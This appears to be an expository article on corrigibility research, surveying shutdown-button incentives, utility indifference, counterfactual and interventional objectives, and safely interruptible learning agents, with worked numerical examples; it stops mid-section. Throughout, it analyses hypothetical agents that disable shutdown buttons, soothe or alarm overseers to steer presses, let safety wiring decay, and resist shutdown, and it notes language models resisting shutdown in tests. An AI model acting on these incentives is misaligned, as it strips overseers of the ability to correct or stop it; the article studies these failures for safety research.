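# Counterfactual reasoning and information bottlenecks as tools for making AI agents corrigible

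## Corrigibility and why an agent might manipulate the people overseeing it

An AI agent is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate their decisions about whether to do so. The idea comes from AI safety research, and the reason for it is that people who write down a complicated goal for a machine will probably get part of it wrong the first time. This hardly matters with a weak machine, because someone can stop it and rewrite it. But the abilities that make a capable agent good at pursuing a faulty goal may also make it good at keeping people from changing that goal.

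In this literature, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define a policy as a function from histories (everything the agent has observed and done so far) to probabilities over its next action. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome under that policy. The overseer is the person or people entitled to correct, instruct or stop the agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Much of the difficulty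 is in deciding what counts as "inappropriately", because any agent that acts in view of its overseers will influence them somehow.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion and set four minimum requirements. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. make no attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
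3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too.

The same paper separately lists five desiderata for a narrower task, writing a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. Later authors, such as Nayebi (2026), sometimes treat that list as the definition of corrigibility, which is why some accounts list five conditions and others four.

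### The shutdown button

The shutdown button is the standard stand-in for any channel through which an overseer stops or redirects an agent. Soares and colleagues chose it because shutdown is the crudest correction, and a designer who cannot get an agent to accept even that is unlikely to get it to accept subtler ones. They did not expect anyone to secure a real machine with such a button. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again.

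An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might resist shutdown. Finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 5. The overseer will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 = 71.5. Disabling the button lowers its utility by 2 but makes finishing the task certain, for a total of 98, so the agent disables the button. It resists because a stopped agent finishes fewer tasks, even though the designer never asked for resistance and the calculation includes no fear or will to survive.

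Fixing this by making shutdown worth more can give the agent a reason to press the button itself. If shutdown is worth 120, leaving the button alone yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 120 = 106, while pressing it yields 118 if pressing also subtracts 2.

| The agent's first action | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 100 | Shutdown worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 71.5 | 100 | 106 |
| Disable it (cost 2) | 98 | 98 | 98 |
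| Press it (cost 2) | 3 | 98 | 118 |

The designer therefore has to deal with two possible incentives in the agent, one to prevent correction and one to cause it. An agent with the second incentive is merely useless if it can switch itself off. If the button is out of its reach, however, it has a reason to get a person to press it, and as Soares and colleagues point out, one way to do that is to behave badly enough to alarm people.

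Two of their theorems state the general case. For any action that carries a utility penalty and makes a press less likely, there is a value of shutdown below which the agent prefers that action to leaving things alone. For any penalized action that makes a press more likely, there is a value above which the agent prefers it. In the example, where s is the value of shutdown, the agent prefers to disable the button when 0.3 × (100 − s) is greater than 2, which means s is below about 93.3. It prefers to press the button when 0.7 × (s − 100) is greater than 2, which means s is above about 102.9. Between those values the agent leaves the button alone, but only because of the penalty for tampering. If the penalty falls from 2 to 0.2, the safe range shrinks to between about 99.3 and 100.3. A more capable agent presumably faces a smaller penalty, so the range is narrowest for the most capable agents,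 where it matters most.

A well-chosen number can also become wrong when circumstances change. If the task by luck becomes worth 200, a value of 100 for shutdown is again too low, because disabling the button yields 198 and leaving it alone yields 170. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a utility function that recomputes the compensation for each action the agent might take, but they found faults in that too.

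A penalty of 30 for disabling the button lowers the expected utility of that option to 68, below the 71.5 for leaving the button alone. But suppose the agent can also soothe the overseer by talking to them, which uses up 2 units of utility and lowers the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.05. This option has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 5 − 2 = 93.25, and the rule against disabling the button does not cover it. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for this reason. They argue that a penalized agent still has an incentive to influence its programmers, so it will look for methods that the definition of "deception" or "tampering" left out. They would prefer an agent without that incentive.

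They also doubt that making an agent uncertain about its goal is enough. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It would learn from people whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them. This is because it has no doubt about the mistaken part of its goal, which is that it should maximise internal satisfaction.

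In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley that extends this reasoning beyond the toy example with three options. An agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses the button will reliably choose to prevent a press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably choose to cause one. The proof needs six assumptions about the agent's preferences. Most are standard in decision theory, but one is specific to this problem. It says that the agent cares only about what tampering with the button leads to, not about the tampering itself. The theorem would not apply to an agent that minded tampering for its own sake, but its designer would again have to define tampering.

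Thorstad also doubts that such results show much about catastrophe. Self-preservation helps with many individual goals, but an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and these may outweigh self-preservation. He grants that some current language models resist shutdown in some tests, but denies that this supports predictions about situations where resistance would be disastrous. His doubt is fair, but the arithmetic above still shows that an agent of a certain kind has a reason to interfere with its overseers. How many real systems are of that kind is an empirical question.

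### Seeing a press and setting one

Most of the proposed remedies depend on the distinction between observing that something has happened and making it happen. A small causal graph, in which arrows show what influences what, can explain this distinction. Its three variables are the agent's action, the person's wish to press the button, and whether the button is pressed. One arrow runs from the action to the wish, because people react to what the agent does. Another runs from the wish to the button, because people who want to press it usually do. A third runs directly from the action to the button, because the agent might jam it or push it.

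Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that the agent is equally likely to act carefully or recklessly and doesn't interfere with the button. The overseer wants to press the button with probability 0.1 after careful behaviour and 0.9 after reckless behaviour, and the button is pressed exactly when the overseer wants it to be. Someone who sees the button pressed should then assign probability 0.9 to the agent having been reckless. If a technician instead tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button, a press is no evidence about the agent, and the probability of recklessness stays at 0.5.

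The technician's action is an intervention, usually written do(X = x), which sets a variable to a value by cutting it off from its usual causes. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, explain it with a garden sprinkler that runs according to the season. Someone who notices the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who has just turned it on by hand cannot. To represent turning it on, the analyst deletes the equation that normally determines the sprinkler's state, writes "on" in its place, and leaves every other equation as it was. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked theorem that for two variables with a common cause and no causal arrow between them, forcing the first leaves the probabilities of the second unchanged, whereas observing the first may shift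 them.

Interventions also give an exact meaning to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if some variable had a different value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill on high with well-done meat on it. To find what would have happened with a low flame, one sets the flame to low, removes the arrows that point into it, and works out the rest. The meat comes out rare but the gas knob stays on high, because the intervention changes only the flame's effects, not its causes.

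The designer's choice of which variable the intervention sets matters a great deal. If the agent evaluates its plans with the person's wish held fixed, the arrow from action to wish is gone, so the agent gains nothing by soothing or alarming anyone. The arrows into the button remain, so jamming it still affects the evaluation. Holding the button itself fixed makes jamming pointless too, but it also makes mending a broken wire pointless, which fits poorly with the third of the four requirements.

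### Bits and mutual information

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits pick out one of four equally likely possibilities, and ten bits pick out one of 1,024. When one answer is more likely than the other, the answer carries less than one bit on average. For example, if an overseer presses a button with probability 0.3, learning whether they pressed it gives about 0.88 bits on average.

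Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the example with the reckless agent, an onlooker starts with one bit of uncertainty about how the agent behaved. After seeing what the overseer wishes, the onlooker has about 0.47 bits left, so the mutual information between action and wish is about 0.53 bits. If the technician's coin had set the wish as well, the mutual information would be zero.

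Channels are also useful for safety because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) uses this result, called the data processing inequality, in its analysis. If an agent receives only the state of one button at one moment from a person, it can learn at most one bit about that person from that signal, however capable it is.

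### Two remedies

The first remedy has the agent evaluate its plans as if it could not influence the overseer's feedback. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms, rewards should depend on an "unriggable" event, one whose probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A real person's wish to press a button is riggable, so the designer substitutes a wish set by intervention. In the earlier example, soothing talk was worth 93.25 to the agent. If the agent instead holds the probability of a wish to press at 0.3, talk only lowers its prospects by 2, to 69.5, compared with 71.5 for doing nothing. Disabling the button still yields 98, however, so the design also needs a way to make the agent let the wish take effect. *Stop button* (2021), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, adds a utility function that rewards the agent for stopping in the case where people want it to stop,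 and for its ordinary task in the case where they do not.

The second remedy limits what the agent can learn or convey. An overseer who accepts only a ten-bit answer leaves the agent a choice among 1,024 messages, which gives it little room to persuade. Limiting what the overseer sends also helps, since a one-bit button that shuts the agent down at the first press gives it very little information about how its overseers react to it. Both limits also restrict useful communication. For example, an overseer who can only say "stop" cannot explain what went wrong. Even a single "yes" to the wrong question can do a lot of harm, so the number of bits does not measure how harmful a message could be. The phrase "information bottleneck" entered this subject through tailcalled's sequel, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), where it means a narrow channel that carries few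 bits from overseer to agent. The better-known method of that name, introduced for data compression in Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's *The information bottleneck method* (1999), looks for a short code for one variable that keeps as much information as possible about another.

The sequel is about a weakness in the first remedy that the second might make up for. An agent that treats feedback as independent of its own behaviour relies on a false assumption, and real feedback is evidence against it. In the constructed example, each round of behaviour and feedback provides on average 0.53 bits of evidence that people respond to the agent. One round gives odds of only about 1.4 to 1, but ten independent rounds give 5.3 bits, or roughly 40 to 1. By then, an agent trained only on feedback that ignored its behaviour can probably tell that it is out of distribution, meaning that its situation is reliably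 distinguishable from those in training. Its good behaviour in training then no longer guarantees that it will respect what people say.

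## Cancelling the agent's stake in the shutdown button (2010 to 2017)

In the earlier example, any fixed reward for shutdown became too large or too small once the agent's prospects changed. An alternative is to adjust the reward as those prospects change, so that pressing the button always leaves the agent exactly as well off as it expected to be otherwise. The agent is then indifferent to the button being pressed, because by its own evaluation it gains nothing from making that more or less likely.

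The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. Normally the AI would first try to disable the explosives or the detonator, or stop the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would gain nothing from that step. A plan without the step is simpler and less likely to fail, so an AI that did turn would most likely leave the detonator alone.

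Setting the value of destruction by hand would require the designers to know what defection is worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they would simply set it to zero. Armstrong's method needs no such knowledge. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, wired up so that X = 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X, and call them E₁ where X turns out to be 1 and E₀ where it turns out to be 0. If u is the AI's original utility function and U is its average over a set of worlds, then each world in E₁ gets the new utility

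v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

and every other world keeps its old one. In the numbers of the earlier example, where finishing the task is worth 100 and being stopped is worth 5, a world in which the AI is stopped now counts as 5 − 5 + 100 = 100. If the AI first cuts the wire at a cost of 2, it gets 98 whatever X turns out to be, so cutting the wire is a waste.

Armstrong proves that before X happens, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X = 1. He prefers a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays constant. If the AI could work out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, the formula would also involve dividing zero by zero. He is cautious about using the method in practice. People probably could not sort possible worlds by their histories, so the AI would have to do it, and delegating this is dangerous. A self-improving AI might also keep the formula but defeat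 its purpose, for instance by valuing defection more highly in worlds where X never happens.

### The correction term of 2015

A person's decision to press a button is very unlike a quantum measurement, since the agent can influence it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted his idea to agents whose utility functions change, and Soares and colleagues built a variation of it into their model of the shutdown button. Their agent has an ordinary utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S. If no press comes, it counts U_N. After a press, it counts U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

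f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E is the expected value given the action and the condition after the bar. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutdown, which removes its reason to cause a press.

In the example, the correction is 100 − 5 = 95. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (5 + 95) = 100, and disabling it is worth 98. Soothing the overseer, which was the best way around a penalty for tampering, also drops to 98. If luck raises the task's value to 200, the correction rises to 195, so leaving the button alone is worth 200 and disabling it is worth 198. The agent still shuts down after the button is pressed, because the correction is by then a constant and its remaining options differ only in U_S.

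The agent can know exactly how its behaviour affects the overseer and still be indifferent. Further feedback about this effect does not weaken its indifference, because the correction is calculated from the same probabilities. This is an advantage over any method that relies on the agent believing it has no influence.

The drawbacks come from the same calculation. Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a] alone, and therefore plans as though nobody will press the button. Suppose someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if the button is not pressed and loses 50 if it is. With a 0.3 chance of a press, the bet loses 14.3 on average, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 50 = −14.3. The corrected agent takes it anyway, because the bet raises the value without a press from 100 to 101, and the correction makes up the loss if there is a press.

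The agent also has no incentive to maintain the button. Suppose the wire to the button will decay unless the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to maintain it. The agent expects a utility of 99 if it maintains the wire, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 100 if it doesn't, so it lets the wire decay.

The same reasoning applies to whatever the agent builds. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including code to halt the machines after a press lowers U_N by 1, and that U_S assigns −1,000 to a press that leaves them running. If the agent omits the halting code, its correction grows from 95 to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so it still expects 100 in total, compared with 99 for the safe software. No loss in U_S is large enough to outweigh even the smallest gain in U_N, because the correction fully offsets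 the loss. An agent that can rewrite itself has just as little reason to keep its own shutdown code.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, traces this to the minus sign in front of U_S, which rewards the agent for making shutdown go badly. Calculating the correction once and then freezing it does not help, because the agent would disapprove of its own later versions, which would use a different value. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's 2015 version avoids the neglect of shutdown behaviour but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. They add that it is unclear how many resources an agent should devote to preserving its button. An agent told to preserve it above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still works.

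### Managing the news

The correction also gives the agent a reason to influence when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. Suppose it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. E[U_N | no press] then leaves out every tails outcome and equals 10, so the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads any more likely.

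If the agent can't reach the button, it can commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button. It also has a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good luck, so if the overseers would shut it down on hearing news that scores very high under U_N, the agent gains by changing the overseers. Arbital describes a related design in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent. If an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth, this agent arranges to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then plans as though the chance of a hit had fallen to 25 percent.

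The problem arises because conditioning on the absence of a press treats that absence as evidence about the coin. Intervening on the button avoids this. If the agent evaluates its actions by E[U_N | do(no press); a], the intervention cuts every arrow into the button, including the one from the coin through the arm. The coin then lands heads half the time whether or not the arm exists, and the arm is worth 5 minus the utility lost in building it. Soares and colleagues suggested in 2015 that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left the details to later work. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah later based an objective on such an intervention.

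Intervening on the button does not solve the problem of the neglected wire, however. With the button held unpressed, maintaining the wire is still worth 99 and letting it decay is worth 100. Soares and colleagues expected this problem to be harder to fix than the news problem, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

### Five kinds of indifference

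By 2017 there were enough variants for Armstrong and O'Rourke to sort them by purpose. Some make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. Others make the agent behave as if an event could never happen, and still others let the agent's reward function change without the agent preparing for it.

Their running example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and judging by a guest's looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot can ask for identification, but this reduces its reward by 1. Human staff recheck one guest in a hundred, correct any mistake and deduct 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Giving wristbands only to guests who look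 old enough yields an expected reward of about 0.50 per guest, while giving them to everybody yields 0.99, so the robot gives everybody a wristband and later a drink.

In the formulas below, I(X) is 1 if event X happened and 0 if not, or a probability in between if the agent cannot tell. R, R′, R₀ and R₁ are reward functions, and V is expected future reward.

| Method | Reward the agent maximises | What the agent is indifferent to |
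|---|---|---|
| Compound reward | I(X₀)R₀ + I(X₁)R₁ + …, where no policy changes the probability of any X | The events X, which are out of its control anyway |
| Policy counterfactual | I(Y)R₀ + (1 − I(Y))R₁, where Y means "X would have happened under a default policy" | Whether X really happens |
| Causal counterfactual | I(Y₀)R₀ + I(Y₁)R₁, where Y₀ and Y₁ are uncontrollable stand-ins for "not X" and "X" | The probability of X before it is settled |
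| Effective disbelief | I(Z)c + (1 − I(Z))R, where c is a constant and Z is uncontrollable | Anything that matters only if Z happens |
| Corrective reward | R′ + C, where C = V*(R) − V(R′) at the moment of change | The coming change from R to R′ |

V*(R) is the most the agent could still have earned under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. The corrective reward is therefore similar to the correction term of 2015. One difference is that the corrective reward depends on everything that has happened up to the change. An agent whose coin has already landed tails receives the compensation for tails, which is 0, so it gains nothing from the arm.

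For the wristband robot, a suitable default policy is to check everyone's identification. "Would have had a wristband" then means "is old enough", and the robot cannot change a guest's age. Under effective disbelief, Z is the event that no human checks the guest. If Z occurs, the robot gets a constant reward whatever it does, so it behaves as if staff were going to check everyone. With either method, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

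The two counterfactual methods give different results when people want to use the event to control the agent. Suppose a museum robot whose default policy is to stand still knocks over a statue, and a guard presses its shutdown button. Under the policy counterfactual, the robot's reward depends on whether the guard would have pressed the button if the robot had stood still. He would not have, so the reward still favours the robot's ordinary task, and it carries on. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that this method gives people no control in the actual world, and they offer the causal counterfactual for that purpose. This method replaces "no press" with a stand-in event that can never be more probable than the lowest probability of "no press" that the agent could bring about. Once it is certain that the guard has pressed the button, the stand-in has probability zero, so only the shutdown reward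 remains and the robot stops.

Suitable stand-ins are hard to find. *The best value indifference method so far*, an online post, proposes using rare quantum events that force the button down or hold it up, with an agent that cares only about the worlds where one of these events occurs. Another post, *Translation counterfactual*, objects that a forced press differs from a human one, so the rewards the agent expects after each will generally differ too. People tend to press a shutdown button when something has gone wrong, but a quantum event would also force it down on ordinary days. An agent that cares only about forced presses could therefore be badly prepared for the emergencies in which people would use the button.

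Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the agent knows the true probabilities of what follows from its actions. If its model of the world is wrong, the designer must calculate the rewards with that model. Another weakness of corrective rewards is that the agent has no incentive to protect the correction, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a slightly smaller deduction for the new reward would make the correction more stable.

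### Learning agents that ignore interruptions

The agents discussed so far plan with a model of the world, but a reinforcement learning agent may have no model and instead learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) asks whether such an agent would learn to avoid being interrupted. It describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. Going outside therefore often brings no reward, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the interruptions weren't meant to teach it that.

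Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, so that the agent seems to have chosen the different behaviour itself. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms add the immediate reward to a discounted estimate of what comes next:

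- Q-learning uses the estimate for the best next action, whatever the agent actually does.
- Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, including one that an interruption forces on it.

In a small example from the paper, an agent can move between two states and earn 1 at every step, or stay in the first state and earn 0.9. Each step counts half as much as the one before it, so moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. In the second state, interruptions sometimes force the agent to take an action that earns 0. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still learns a value of 2, because it calculates its estimate as if the best action will follow. A modified "Safe Sarsa" also learns 2, because it replaces the forced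 action in its estimate with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke later showed that these results fit their scheme of corrective rewards, in which Q-learning needs a correction of zero and Sarsa needs one equal to the difference that the forced action makes to its estimate.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume finitely many states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of actions it chooses at random falls towards zero.

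The guarantee holds only in the limit because the agent must keep trying actions. If a signal always interrupted the agent in some state, the agent would never try its other actions there and could not learn their value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let it ignore some signals, and the probability that a signal takes effect rises towards 1 over time. They prove that the schedule 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent ignores an interruption signal about 7 percent of the time after a million steps, and about 5 percent after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the exploration that the proof depends on. The theorem also does not bound how far the agent's behaviour may be distorted at any given time before its estimates converge.

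Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although for this agent only the average shortfall over time goes to zero. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown, and Thorstad counts their work among the formal results that others have used against the claim that shutdown is difficult. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every kind of learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible. Scheduled interruptions are also an unsolved problem. An agent that is shut down at two every morning ought to put its work in order beforehand, but it has no reason to if it acts as though it will never be interrupted again.

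Arbital objects that the algorithms succeed because the agents are limited. Q-learning ignores interruptions because its update rule cannot represent them, and the agents in these proofs cannot modify themselves. A more capable agent could work out from a description of its own design that a button press means fewer finished tasks, even if it had never been interrupted. Changing how it learns from past interruptions would not prevent it from reaching that conclusion.

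## Treating the button as fixed by intervention (2016 to 2018)

Setting the button by intervention removes the agent's reason to build the mechanical arm in the coin-toss example, but the designer must also decide how much weight to give each button setting in the objective. If "pressed" has zero weight, the agent has no reason to remain able to shut down. If the weights depend on the agent's choice, the agent can gain by shifting them.

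*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) takes the weights from the agent's own behaviour without giving the agent a reason to change them. Olah had the idea and Taylor helped to formalise it. Their opening example is an agent that maximises a reward signal, C, computed by a program with source code B. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite B so that the program outputs higher rewards. Taylor and Olah wanted the agent to maximise the utility of C while ignoring any effect its action has through B. With a shutdown button, B is whether the button is pressed and C is everything that results.

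### An objective with two copies of the agent's choice

The definition uses two probability distributions over actions, d and d′. An action A drawn from d determines how likely each value of B is. A second action A′, drawn separately from d′, then meets a world in which an intervention has already set B. The score of d′ against d is the average utility of what follows:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

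Grouping the terms by the value of B makes it easier to read:

v_d(d′) = Σ_b P(B = b | d) × E[U(C) | do(B = b), d′]

The probabilities P(B = b | d) stay fixed when the agent compares one d′ with another, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. A distribution d is a solution if it is a best response to itself, meaning that no d′ scores higher against d than d does. Without this condition, d could be any distribution, and the agent might plan for a press probability unrelated to how often people press the button when the agent acts.

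Often no single action meets the condition, but some mixture of actions always does if the agent has finitely many to choose from. The set of distributions over those actions is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Every distribution d has at least one best response, and any mixture of two best responses to d is also a best response. The best responses also have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of distributions approaches d and their best responses approach d′, then d′ is a best response to d. Kakutani's fixed point theorem shows that under these conditions at least one d is among its own best responses. The same theorem guarantees equilibria in games, and Taylor and Olah note that a program for finding Nash equilibria could find a solution here. They expect exact solutions to be hard to compute in practice, but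 think the definition also works for approximate ones.

In the first worked example, the agent has four possible actions. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips produced. If it is pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first, and 0 for either way of making paperclips.

| Action | Is there really a press? | Utility if B is set to "no press" | Utility if B is set to "press" | Score if each has probability ½ |
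|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | No | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes, by the agent | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by people | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

Neither action is the best choice for an agent that is certain to take it. If the agent is certain to shut down immediately, it can be certain that the button won't be pressed, and with B held at "no press" it would do better to make ten paperclips. If it is certain to make ten paperclips, it can be certain of a press, and with B held at "press" it would do better to shut down. Let p be the probability of a press. Shutting down has an expected score of 10p and making ten paperclips has an expected score of 10(1 − p), so the two are equal only at p = ½. The agent therefore takes each action half the time, which makes the probability of a press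 ½, as required.

Under this rule, the agent never gains by tampering with the button. Pressing the button scores 5p, compared with 10p for shutting down without pressing it, and destroying the button scores 9(1 − p), compared with 10(1 − p) for leaving it intact and making ten paperclips.

However, the agent expects a score of 5 but actually gets 0, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down without making paperclips, and people do press it when it makes ten. It would have earned 9 by destroying the button or 5 by pressing it. A simpler example from the discussion of the post shows the same gap between expected and actual scores. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent gets 1 point if the two differ. The agent can never win that point, but its solution is to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and expect half a point.

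As with the correction term, the agent can know how it influences the button and still leave it alone. The probability it assigns to a press is also right on average, so its good behaviour doesn't depend on a false belief that further feedback would expose.

Taylor and Olah thought the objective "seems quite similar to utility indifference". They hoped it could remove any incentive that works through a definable channel, but they foresaw difficulty in defining the channel precisely.

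### Ten steps of paperclips

A longer game, with ten steps, shows what the rule does when the agent can watch the button and react. On each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy it, or shut down for the rest of the game. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless it has destroyed the button. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps it spends shut down if the button is pressed.

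None of the obvious plans is a best response to itself. Making a paperclip on every step leads to a press, and given a press, the agent should have shut down at once. Shutting down at once leads to no press, and given no press, the agent should have made ten paperclips. Destroying the button wastes the first step, so the agent makes nine paperclips instead of ten. Pressing the button also wastes a step.

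Taylor and Olah proposed a mixture as the solution, in which the agent stops after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half. People then press the button half the time, and the expected score is 5. But a commenter noticed that the agent can do better against those odds by making eight paperclips and then looking at the button. If it sees a press, it shuts down for the last two steps, and otherwise it makes two more paperclips. This scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, so the proposed mixture is not a solution.

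Later comments worked out the answer. Once the agent has ruled out tampering, it has eleven plans worth considering, one for each number n of paperclips it intends to make before shutting down. Under every plan it also shuts down if it sees a press. Where p is the probability of a press after the eighth paperclip, the plans score as follows:

- For n from 0 to 8, the score is n(1 − p) + (10 − n)p.
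- For n = 9, the score is 9(1 − p) + 2p = 9 − 7p.
- For n = 10, the score is 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p.

If p is below 5/9, intending to make ten paperclips is the best plan, but if the agent always follows it, someone is certain to press the button. If p is above 5/9, shutting down immediately is best, but then nobody ever presses the button. At exactly 5/9, both plans score 50/9, or about 5.6, and every other plan scores less. The agent therefore sets out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9.

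Its real expected utility is far lower, at 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.1. When the agent sets out to make ten paperclips, people press the button after the eighth, and the agent gets 2 for the two steps it spends shut down. When it shuts down immediately, it gets nothing.

The agent obeys a press it sees and never touches the button. But it shuts down unasked 4 times in 9, and otherwise it continues until people step in. Many overseers would probably prefer it to make seven paperclips and stop, which actually earns 7. The rule excludes this plan because the only reason to stop at seven is to avoid a press, and the agent is supposed to ignore its effect on the button. The mixture also depends on how the designer scales the two kinds of utility. If each step of shutdown counted ten times as much, the same calculation would put the probability of a press at 1/9, and the agent would shut down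 unasked 8 times in 9.

### Signs that a press is coming

Another example from the discussion shows what else the intervention removes. Someone tosses a fair coin where the agent can see it. The agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then people press the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if people press the button, a staple is worth β if they don't, and any other combination is worth nothing. The agent cannot influence the coin or the button, so the sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

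Suppose α is 10 and β is 8. The sensible policy actually earns 10 after heads and 8 after tails, which is 9 on average. But the objective fixes the probability of a press at one half before accounting for the agent's response to the coin, and then sets the button by intervention. In the world where an intervention holds the button pressed, the coin is as likely to have landed tails as heads, so an agent following the sensible policy makes a staple half the time. That policy scores ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5. Making a paperclip every time scores 5, so the agent ignores the coin and earns 5 instead of 9. The agent always makes paperclips when α is greater than β, and always makes staples when β is greater. The sensible policy can be a solution only when the two are equal, and then it ties with every other policy.

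The intervention cuts the arrow from the coin to the button. This made the arm useless in the earlier example, but here it discards information the agent could have used innocently.

One participant in the discussion thought this was the right result, because the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to disregard the button. Another thought that a corrigible agent that sees signs people are about to shut it down should conclude that its goal is probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown early, before it does more damage, without trying to influence the decision. The second view seems closer to the purpose of the button, because an agent midway through a dangerous operation would be much safer if it started winding down when it saw someone running towards the button.

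### Factoring the button out

Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested a simpler way to disregard a channel. An agent that has seen evidence e would ordinarily score an action a by averaging over the possible states of the button, with weights P(b | a, e). Armstrong drops the action from the weights:

score(a) = Σ_b P(b | e) × E[U(C) | b, a, e]

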